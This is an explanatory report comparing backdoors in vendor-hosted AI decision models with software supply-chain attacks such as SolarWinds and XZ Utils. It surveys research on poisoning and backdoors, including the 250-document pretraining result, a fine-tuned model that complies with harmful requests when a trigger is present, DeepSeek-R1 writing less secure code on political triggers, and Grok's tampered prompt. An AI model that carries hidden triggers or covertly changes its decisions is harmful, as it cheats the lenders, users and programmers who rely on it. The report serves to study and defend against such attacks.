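# Backdoors in vendor-hosted AI decision models compared with software supply-chain attacks

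## Software supply-chain attacks and hosted decision models

Banks, insurers and hospitals increasingly rely on AI models built and run by outside firms for important decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim or freeze a transaction. A *decision model* is one whose output determines or strongly influences such a decision. If someone tampers with the model before it is deployed, every organisation that relies on it inherits the fault. The main worry is a *model backdoor*, a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen.

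In a software supply-chain attack, an intruder gets into a software vendor's network and corrupts the product before the vendor ships it, and the product then compromises the data or systems of the customers who install it. This definition comes from *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report on the best-known case by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *Outsourced Intelligence*, a commentary of February 2026, argues that a compromised decision model would be worse because it would be harder to remove, wide in its effects, and difficult to tell apart from a model that has simply gone wrong. Any test of that argument has to start from what software supply-chain attacks did in practice, which was more complicated than the usual summary of SolarWinds suggests.

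### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion product lets IT staff monitor a network and manage the devices on it. Intruders were inside the company's network as early as January 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. How they got in remains unsettled. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, which SolarWinds published about five months after the attack became public, lists three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed passwords, or a deceptive message to an employee.

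The intruders studied SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes the test insertions as empty classes, which are containers for code with nothing in them. The intruders inserted the backdoor itself in February 2020.

Programmers write source code, and a build server compiles it into the files that customers run. The intruders targeted SolarWinds' build server and left its stored source code unchanged. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, reconstructs how the tool they installed there worked. Once a second, the tool checked whether the server had started compiling Orion. When it had, the tool swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish, and put the original back, so a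 SolarWinds developer who read the source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong. Much of the tool's design was meant to prevent failed builds, which would have led developers to look for the cause. The tool swapped the file only if the original was exactly the version the intruders expected, and the inserted code turned off compiler warnings around itself.

A digital signature lets a customer confirm that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since the holder signed it. SolarWinds signed its software after the tampering, so the signature covered the backdoor too. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the disclosure by the security firm that discovered the attack, dates the signature on one tampered file to 24 March 2020. Customers who checked that signature learned,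 correctly, that SolarWinds had made the file, but they could not learn from it whether SolarWinds' build server was sound.

Customers could download the tampered updates from late March to early June 2020. Once on a customer's server, the backdoor waited a random 12 to 14 days, then checked for antivirus and forensic tools and held off if certain ones were running. It contacted the attackers only after these checks, in traffic that imitated Orion's own reports to SolarWinds. Their reply permanently shut down the backdoor on some machines, and on others they used it to run commands, copy files and install more malware.

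That selection explains the gap between the two numbers that people quote about SolarWinds. *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company said it had notified about 33,000 Orion customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a tampered version. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. Some of the 18,000 had downloaded the update but never installed it, and others had installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not reach its operators. The attackers pursued only a few of the rest, mostly targets of intelligence value, and the organisations they compromised included nine US federal agencies.

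The lower figure is roughly one recipient in 180. It deserves some caution because it is the vendor's own estimate, based on a sample of the address look-ups that infected servers made, and the vendor had an interest in a small number. SolarWinds describes it as consistent with US government estimates, while GAO repeats it as the company's figure. It also excludes victims the same attackers reached only by other means. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) that the attackers did use other means.

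In November 2020 FireEye, itself a victim of the SolarWinds attack, noticed that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. The firm's head, Kevin Mandia, recalled in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* that the alert had a severity of zero. Staff asked the employee about the phone anyway and learned that he had not registered it. The investigation that followed led back to SolarWinds' Orion update. FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after SolarWinds signed the first tampered file and nearly two years after the intruders' earliest known presence at the company. The clue came from a login the attackers made after the backdoor had let them in, so FireEye would not have had it if they had left the backdoor idle there.

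FireEye released *indicators of compromise* along with its findings. These are shareable signs of an intrusion, such as a file's digital fingerprint or a network address. The tampered file had more than one fingerprint because the backdoor had gone out in several Orion updates, but customers could immediately search their own machines for any fingerprint FireEye had listed.

Removal was easy or very hard, depending on what the attackers had done after the backdoor opened. On the day of FireEye's disclosure, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected Orion systems. This dealt with most of the problem where the backdoor had at most sent its first signal to the attackers. Where the attackers had moved further into the network, CISA's later guidance was to cut the whole network off from the internet for three to five days, rebuild the machines they had altered and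 reset every password in the central directory of accounts. If they had obtained administrator credentials, CISA considered a complete rebuild safest in many cases. FireEye had already cautioned against installing the corrected Orion version over the old one, because this could destroy evidence and leave other backdoors in place.

Of the 23 civilian agencies whose reports GAO reviewed, six said they lacked the records to determine what had happened on their networks. In January 2022, more than a year after the attack was discovered, GAO said the attackers might still have undetected access. A patch can therefore replace the tampered file without ending the intrusion.

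SolarWinds redesigned its build process. It now compiles its products in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

### A case caught early

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 entered the supply chain by a different route and was discovered much sooner. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan earned the maintainer's trust and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024, a new release carried a backdoor that, on some systems, would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the service that handles remote logins. Part of the mechanism was in the packaged release but not the public source code, so here too, reading the source would not have revealed the whole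 attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then, the tampered versions had reached mostly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, and the stable editions that most servers run had not adopted them. Open code helped Freund, but so did the delay, and a backdoor that didn't slow logins might have spread much further.

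### Weights, training and hosting

Both attacks hid instructions in a program. A decision model instead contains *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A very small credit model might multiply an applicant's income, existing debt and number of missed payments each by its own weight, add the results, and approve the application if the total exceeds a cut-off. Large models chain many such sums and can have billions of weights.

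A program sets the weights during *training*. Many times over, it runs the model on past cases, compares the outputs with what really happened (such as which borrowers repaid), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file of numbers that works well on cases like those in the training data but that a human reader cannot follow line by line. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, calls such files opaque and points out that somebody who tampers with the numbers can make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. A *trigger* is the input feature or circumstance that activates a backdoor, and the *payload* is what the model then does.

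Few firms train a large model from scratch. An *upstream developer* trains a general base model, and a *vendor* adapts it by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, task-specific dataset such as several years of loan records. A vendor may also train a smaller credit model itself, without an upstream developer. The *serving stack* is the software, instructions, routing and hardware through which a model answers requests. A change anywhere in it can alter a decision without changing the model's weights.

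One of the two ways an organisation can use a model is to download it from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Developers load the model file into their own software, fine-tune it if they wish, then test and deploy it. Because the weights are on the organisation's own machines, it can take a fingerprint of the file, keep an old copy, or give the model to a specialist to examine. Most of the *Communications of the ACM* article deals with a danger specific to downloaded models, in which an attacker hides malicious code in the model file and the code runs when a developer loads it. This is a conventional software attack delivered through a model file, and it affects whoever opens the file.

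An organisation can also use a *vendor-hosted model*, which runs on the vendor's machines. A lender, the *customer* here, sends an application to the vendor over the network and gets back a score or a decision. The customer never holds the weights, so it has no file to fingerprint and no update to install. The vendor can replace the model at any time, for good or bad reasons, and the customer may learn of the change only if the vendor announces it or the answers start to look different. Orion customers who read FireEye's disclosure could search their own disks, whereas a lender who read a similar disclosure about its credit model would have to ask the vendor.

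### A running example

Later sections use the following hypothetical example to put figures on the comparison. One vendor hosts a credit model for 40 lenders. Each lender sends it 10,000 applications a month, and the model approves 87% of them. An attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model approve any application carrying a trigger. Each month, this turns five refusals per lender into approvals and changes no other decisions.

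| Each month | One lender | All 40 lenders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applications | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| Approvals without the backdoor | 8,700 | 348,000 |
| Refusals without the backdoor | 1,300 | 52,000 |
| Refusals turned into approvals | 5 | 200 |
| Approval rate with the backdoor | 87.05% | 87.05% |

Over a year, the backdoor causes the model to approve 2,400 loans it would otherwise have refused, 60 at each lender. The attacker doesn't need to access any lender's network or steal a lender's passwords. An accomplice submits a loan application containing the trigger, and the lender pays out.

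### The public record

Nothing like this example had become public by February 2026. *Outsourced Intelligence* reports no publicly confirmed case of a hosted credit model secretly approving fraudulent loans, or of a claims model in live use misjudging claims because of a planted trigger. The commentary is one practitioner's reading of public reports, not a systematic survey, and it does not cover the months since.

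The incidents it does cite are of related kinds. Some involve models or chatbots that failed with no apparent attacker, as when Zillow wrote down US$304 million of housing stock in 2021 after trouble with its price forecasts. Others involve attacks on the tools around software and models, such as the August 2025 compromise of packages belonging to Nx, a set of software build tools, which reportedly exposed more than 5,500 private code repositories. Attackers can clearly reach the places where people build models, but none of these cases shows anyone using that access to change a model's decisions.

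The gap in the public record offers little reassurance. For a case to be recorded, someone has to notice odd decisions, someone with access to the model has to investigate and establish intent, and someone has to publish the findings. In the running example, this process could easily stall at the first step, because the lender's 60 extra bad loans a year are scattered among all its other bad loans. Approval rates also change without any attack, which is known as *drift*. In the commentary's hypothetical example, a model approves 87% of applications in one quarter and 79% in the next because the economy and the applicants have changed. That drop is 160 times as large as the change the backdoor causes.

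The lack of reported model backdoors does not suggest that hidden ones exist, either. Perhaps nobody has yet found one worth the effort. An intruder with deep access to a credit vendor could steal customer data and sell it, which is a more familiar crime with a quicker return. A fraudster who wants bad loans approved can forge payslips or bribe a loan officer.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that any particular backdoor doesn't exist. Suppose that, if the backdoor existed, there would be a probability *q* that someone had exposed it by now. The lack of exposure then multiplies the odds that it exists by 1 − *q*. If *q* is 10%, a person who began at a 50% chance should come down to about 47%. The lack of exposure is stronger evidence that such backdoors aren't common. If 50 were in service, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, the probability that all of them would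 stay hidden is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. But if *q* were 1%, that probability would be about 60%. With no confirmed case from which to estimate *q*, there is little basis for choosing between these two values.

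## What counts as a backdoor in a model

The Orion backdoor was a piece of code, and nobody disputed what it was once FireEye had found it. A model backdoor, however, is a pattern in the model's answers, and many accidental faults also produce odd patterns, so the term needs an exact definition.

### Two conditions

Let *f* be the clean model, the one the vendor would have served if nobody had interfered, and let *g* be the tampered one. Write *T*(*x*) for an input *x* with the trigger added, and *y* for the output the attacker wants. Then *g* has a backdoor, relative to *f*, if both of these hold for a randomly chosen ordinary input *x*:

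1. P[ *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) ] ≤ ε
2. P[ *g*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*, given that *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *y* ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε and δ are small. The first condition means that the two models almost always agree on ordinary inputs. The second means that the backdoored model gives the attacker's output on nearly every triggered input that the clean model would have answered differently. The probability in the second condition is the *attack success rate*.

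The words "given that" matter because the credit model approves 87% of applications anyway. If an attacker added the trigger to random applications and counted approvals, even an untouched model would score about 87%. Counting only the applications that *f* refuses lowers that score to zero. In the running example, the backdoored model approves every application with the trigger, so δ is zero, and it changes no other decisions, so ε is also zero. Even if the five triggered applications count as ordinary traffic, *f* and *g* disagree on 5 decisions in 10,000, or 0.05%.

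An accuracy test is unlikely to detect a backdoor with such a small ε. Two models can differ in accuracy only where their outputs differ, so the tampering changes accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. Suppose a lender tests *g* on 5,000 past applications and it gets 90% of them right. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, some 16 times the largest possible effect of the backdoor.

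The trigger can vary from one input to another instead of being a fixed mark such as a code word. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a dishonest provider. The provider can use a secret key to work out a tiny change to any applicant's details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that reverses the decision, so two triggered applications may have no visible feature in common.

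### BadNets

The idea of a backdoor planted by an outside trainer goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its scenario, a user sends a trainer some data and the design of a neural network, and the trainer sends back the weights. The user tests the network on examples the trainer has not seen and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a set level. A dishonest trainer therefore has to produce a network that passes this test but answers differently from an honestly trained one whenever an input contains the trigger. Because the user has fixed the design, the trainer can't attach a second network to detect the trigger, so the same weights have to handle both ordinary inputs and those with the trigger.

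Gu and colleagues did this by *poisoning*, which means corrupting a model or its training data to give the model unwanted behaviour. They started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They expanded its training set of 8,612 images with copies that had a sticker on the sign and a false label. They tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, and trained a separate network for each.

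| Network | Average accuracy, no sticker | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no sticker | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

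These networks come close to meeting the second condition. It is less clear whether they meet the first, because the experiment compared accuracy and did not count how often they disagreed with the clean network. The flower network was slightly more accurate than the clean one on average but 3.6 points worse on speed-limit signs, so the two must have disagreed on a fair number of images. The bomb network lost 12 points on speed-limit signs, which would have given a user good reason to question it, but a user who checked only average accuracy might have missed the drop and accepted the network.

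A second test, in which the trigger was meant to produce any wrong label, shows why the definition needs the clean model for comparison. The yellow square reduced the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because a sticker makes a sign harder to read. It reduced the tampered network's accuracy to 1.3%. The backdoor caused only the difference between 82.0% and 1.3%.

The paper also covers downloaded models. The researchers retrained a tampered network to recognise Swedish signs, as a firm might fine-tune a model from a public repository. The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. The trigger reduced the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while the clean equivalent's accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

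In both scenarios, unlike that of a lender using a hosted model, the user ends up with the weights.

### Faults that look similar

Several other faults can make a model give wrong or unexpected answers, and they call for different remedies.

| Fault | What changes | Who intends the result | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model backdoor | The weights, or another part of the hosted system | The attacker | When the trigger is present |
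| Malware in a model file | Code packed with the model or hidden in it | The attacker | When someone loads or runs the file |
| Adversarial example | The input | Whoever submits it | On inputs built to cause an error |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | Whoever wrote the text | When the model takes the text as an instruction |
| Bias | Nothing after training; the data were already skewed | Usually nobody | Routinely, for the people it affects |
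| Drift | The applicants or the economy | Nobody | Across many decisions, often gradually |
| Undisclosed policy | The vendor's rules | The vendor | Whenever the rule applies |
| Silent substitution | The whole model | The vendor intends the swap, though perhaps not its errors | On any input where the two models differ |

Malware in a model file is a conventional software attack, so it is in principle the easiest to separate. Microsoft, in research on backdoor detection published in February 2026, calls ordinary security practices and malware scanners the first line of defence against it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NZ) released with agencies in several other countries, describes an awkward variety in which attackers hide pieces of a malicious program among the model's weights, where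 antivirus software may not scan. The model can perform as expected while the program attacks the machine it runs on, which belongs to the vendor when the model is hosted.

Most of the other faults can be distinguished from a backdoor by asking whether the clean model would have given the same answer. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make an untampered model fail, which Gu and colleagues describe as exploiting a bug in the model. *Prompt injection* works on language models, which can mistake text in a document for an instruction. For example, a loan applicant might hide such text in a supporting letter. In both cases *f* makes the same mistake as *g*, so restoring a clean copy of the model would not help. The same is true of drift and of bias that was in the data from the start.

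Adversarial examples and backdoors can still look alike to the lender, since in both cases a small change to an application reverses the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may discover a natural adversarial example, but only someone with the secret key can use their backdoor. A dishonest trainer could also plant a backdoor in a model that would have had no adversarial examples if trained honestly.

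Silently replacing a model with a cheaper one usually meets neither condition for a backdoor, because the replacement differs from the original on many ordinary inputs and has no trigger.

An undisclosed policy is harder to distinguish from a backdoor. Suppose the vendor secretly approves everyone referred by a company it owns. If such applicants are rare, the rule meets both conditions, and the vendor intends it. Even if vendors are entitled to set rules for their own models, a hidden rule that works against the customer is best treated as a backdoor. The lender loses the same amount whoever wrote the rule, and the attacker in the example from Goldwasser and colleagues is also the provider. If the vendor discloses the rule, the lender can decide whether to accept it.

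### Triggers that nobody planted

All of this requires a clean model for comparison, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give a definition that doesn't need one. A model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is generally accurate, if one fixed way of altering inputs makes it give a chosen wrong answer for most of them, and if a person would still classify the altered inputs as before. Human judgement replaces *f*. Multiplying an applicant's income by ten would turn many refusals into approvals, but it isn't a trigger, because a loan officer would change the decision too.

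This definition does not mention intent, so it includes backdoors that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues searched 56 models from the internet that had undergone ordinary training on clean data and found 315 of these *natural backdoors*, with at least one in every model. In one model that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

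A later paper, *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found that natural backdoors were also common in models that analyse program code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. They were weaker than planted backdoors, and the paper traced them partly to skewed training data. The triggers were often ordinary names in the code that happened to occur with a particular answer. They also carried over between models fine-tuned on the same data, so an attacker might find one in a substitute model and try it on a hosted one.

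The overlap between planted and natural triggers may be unavoidable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set, leaving the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards answering "cat". Adding a small tennis ball to a picture could also make a model answer "tennis ball", even when nobody had tampered with the same set of images. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph, and a viewer can't tell from the picture whether an attacker added the hat. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can separate a planted trigger from a natural feature without some assumption about what the data or the attack looks like.

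### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model released by a Chinese company in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests in which the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. The testers wrote 50 programming tasks in 121 versions each, 120 with different descriptions of whom the code was for and one with no description. They sent each version five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. They ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have caused the results.

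With no sensitive words, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate, which CrowdStrike calls almost 50%. Another language model graded the code, and its judgments of which code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of the cases checked. Grading errors unrelated to the sensitive words would tend to shrink the difference rather than create it. A more serious worry is that each description got only 250 responses. The Tibet figure seems to be near the top of the 121 descriptions, so it probably overstates the effect somewhat.

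Even on these figures, the attack success rate was low. About one in ten programs that would otherwise have been sound became vulnerable, whereas the traffic-sign stickers succeeded more than nine times in ten. That rate is far too low to meet the second condition with any small δ. The attack could still do a lot of harm across thousands of programs, and an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might well prefer a payload that appears only some of the time.

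The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases it fully planned the code and then declined to write it. Since the testers had added no outside filter, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the weights.

Refusals and insecure code may have different origins. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the refusals could result from a deliberate policy. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training led the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general, and that this association affected the code it wrote, but says it lacks the information to settle the question. The definition doesn't resolve this either, because applying it would require a copy of R1 without the political training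 as *f*, and nobody outside DeepSeek has one.

### Grok

There is less doubt that someone acted on purpose in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name, according to SpaceDaily. Another had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, which reports that the replies stopped within a few hours.

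xAI's explanation, quoted by Gizmodo, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's *prompt* at about 3:15 that morning. The prompt is the set of standing instructions a language model receives along with each question. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that the change had got around its code review. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February, too.

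This account relies on the company's own statement. Grok generated a reply to one user stating that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of who gave the instruction.

If xAI is right, someone tampered with the serving stack and left the weights alone. This still changed the answers, and users could not have distinguished it from a change to the weights, so *f* and *g* should stand for the whole hosted system. Grok still fails the first condition because the unwanted answers turned up in conversations about television and baseball, which is why people noticed them so quickly. Someone with the same access could have created a backdoor by writing an instruction that applied only to rare inputs.

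### Does intent belong in the definition?

The two conditions describe what a model does but not why. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty with an even simpler definition, in which the original and altered models differ on at most a share ε of inputs but do differ on the trigger. This definition still holds if the two models are swapped, so an attacker could create the altered model by *removing* an exception. Suppose a credit model has correctly learned to refuse applications with the marks of a known fraud ring. Removing that behavior would let the ring's applications through and leave almost everything else unchanged. Comparing the two models would not show which one had been tampered with, because that depends on who changed what, and when.

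Whether someone planted the trigger deliberately matters in practice. A harmless-looking word that turns five refusals a month into approvals by accident would produce the same figures as the running example. But an attacker who knows the trigger can submit 50 such applications next month, whereas the accidental version will continue at roughly the same rate unless somebody discovers it. Someone who planted one backdoor may also have planted others, or may still have access to the vendor's systems. Retraining might be enough to fix an accident, but after sabotage the vendor also has to investigate its staff and network.

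If a lender's contract requires the vendor to act only on deliberate tampering, however, the lender probably won't be able to prove intent. The vendor can attribute any strange pattern to bias, and the lender has to prove otherwise from the model's answers alone, even though it loses money either way. Leaving intent out of the contract creates a different problem. By the standard of Tao and colleagues, the models they tested averaged between five and six backdoors each, so a vendor could hardly promise to have none. And if every quirk counted as a security breach, customers would soon ignore the warnings.

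A vendor should have to report and investigate whenever a feature with no bearing on the right decision reliably changes the outcome, whether or not anyone intended it. The OECD takes a similar approach in its database of AI incidents. Its entry on an earlier report of CrowdStrike's DeepSeek tests, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), counts the case as an incident because of the harm that flawed code can do. The word "backdoor" is more useful if it is kept for cases with evidence that somebody planted the behaviour. Based on what CrowdStrike has published, DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is not yet such a case, but a company that relied on the code would still have good reason to demand an explanation.

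## Where a compromise can enter: training, fine-tuning, packaging and deployment

An upstream developer trains a base model, a vendor fine-tunes it, someone packages the weights with the code and settings needed to run them, and the vendor deploys the package on its servers. An attacker could plant the running example's backdoor at any of these four stages, which differ in how much access the attack requires and what evidence it leaves.

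| Stage | What the attacker must reach | What changes | What trace remains | Who could notice | Closest step in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Text or records the developer will collect, or the training machines | The base model's weights | The poisoned documents, if the developer keeps its training data | The upstream developer | Accepting outsiders' source code and compiling it |
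| Fine-tuning | The vendor's training examples, or the people who prepare them | The vendor's version of the weights | The examples, and perhaps a record of who added them | The vendor | Modifying another firm's program and recompiling it |
| Packaging | The model file, or the code and settings that go with it | Usually the code around the weights | The altered files | The vendor, or anyone else who downloads the package | Assembling the release that users download |
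| Deployment | The vendor's servers, or a supplier of software for them | Instructions, routing, supporting software or memory | Change logs, if the vendor keeps them | The vendor's operations staff | Configuring and running the program |

### Training

Large language models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, so an attacker may be able to influence one without breaking into anything. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make bigger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

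Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model normally got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. The researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount to see whether extra clean text would dilute the poison. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, and ran every combination three times.

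The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The measure of success was the rise in *perplexity*, which is roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, when trained on the normal amount for its size, and 0.00016% for the largest, so diluting the poison about twentyfold made little difference.

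These proportions make spot checks nearly useless. If the documents in the largest training set were all about as long as the poisoned ones, there would be roughly 155 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. A program can scan the whole set and should be able to filter out gibberish fairly easily, but documents that taught a subtler payload in ordinary prose would be harder to find.

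Gibberish is also a poor payload for fraud, since a lender would soon notice a credit model that returned nonsense. Souly and colleagues tried one other payload at this stage. They trained a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after the trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on and hardly at all on their share of the total. Neither payload involves a judgement like the one a credit model makes. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. The study also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that developers normally give a model before release, so it did not demonstrate an attack on a finished product.

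The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic considers this harder than producing enough documents, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Estimates of the difficulty vary with the source of the text. Souly and colleagues cite a calculation by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27% of one well-known training set. That is more than 1,600 times the share that sufficed for the largest model in the Souly study, although the two figures come from different collections of text.

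Anthropic argues that defenders still have some advantage. The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents in advance, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Inspection helps only if the developer has kept the data and has some idea what to look for. A vendor that receives only the weights can't inspect the training data.

Some poisoning has no trigger. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* that simulated an attack adding medical misinformation to The Pile, an open collection of training text. Models trained on the misinformation became more likely to repeat medical errors. A hospital should worry about this as much as about a backdoor, but these errors appear in ordinary use, without an attacker's signal.

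None of this transfers directly to a small credit model that a vendor trains on a table of past loans, because nobody collects such a table from the open web. To poison it, an attacker would have to get access to records held by a lender, the vendor or a company that sells them data, and that is much closer to a conventional break-in. Poisoning through web data matters more when the vendor builds on a large language model, for instance to read payslips and supporting letters.

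An attacker who can reach the training machines can also attack the *runtime*, the software that carries out a model's calculations on particular hardware. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, which is similar to the one on SolarWinds' build server. Runtimes accept extensions from other companies, partly because their makers can't support every type of chip themselves, and an extension can often read and change the numbers passing through it.

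The researchers built a malicious extension that recognised specially marked training examples and strengthened their effect on the model's weights. A single poisoned image then gave an attack success rate above 97% on three standard image datasets, but had almost no effect without the extension. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the training machines. But an auditor would have only one odd image to find in the dataset, and the vendor's own training program would contain nothing suspicious.

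Software engineers have worried about this kind of attack for decades. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself, so that nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by the code-security company Semgrep, uses the lecture to argue that customers need to know a model's whole lineage. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blogger's reply, accepts the comparison but points to the remedy, which is to rebuild the product independently and compare the results. SolarWinds now does this with three build environments. An outsider could do it for a model only if the developer published the training data as well as the weights.

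Retraining a model is a weaker check than rebuilding software. Two training runs on the same data seldom produce identical weights, so a difference between them proves little. Independent retraining could reveal a compromised training machine, but it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents in the training data, because the second model would learn the same backdoor from them.

### Fine-tuning

A vendor fine-tunes a model on far less data than the upstream developer used, and it chooses that data itself. An attacker therefore has to get examples past the vendor, perhaps through an employee or contractor who prepares the data. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply such data, but that researchers have studied the practicality of attacks through contractors less than that of attacks through web data.

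The same researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. This payload is much closer to the credit example than gibberish is, because the trigger changes a yes-or-no decision from no to yes. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it scored about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

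The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model on OpenAI's servers that customers could fine-tune by uploading examples. An attacker who can supply training examples can therefore plant a backdoor in a hosted model without access to its weights. If the credit vendor retrains its model on records from all 40 lenders, an attacker could use any one lender's database to compromise the model that the other 39 also use.

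An experiment in July 2026 suggested that very few examples might be enough to backdoor a model through fine-tuning. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, described it on social media, according to Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*. That Bulgarian news report draws on the technology site The Register. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she first fine-tuned an open model so that it changed its JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then tried a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and she found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

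The low cost is believable, since fine-tuning is cheap. The rest is hard to assess because neither press report names the model, gives a success rate, states how many clean examples accompanied the ten poisoned ones, or specifies what made the model write the flawed code. If it did so on every request, the first condition for a backdoor would not be met, and a programmer who checked the code might notice quickly. The experiment shows that a small, cheap change can make a model dangerous, but it provides less evidence about whether the change would stay hidden.

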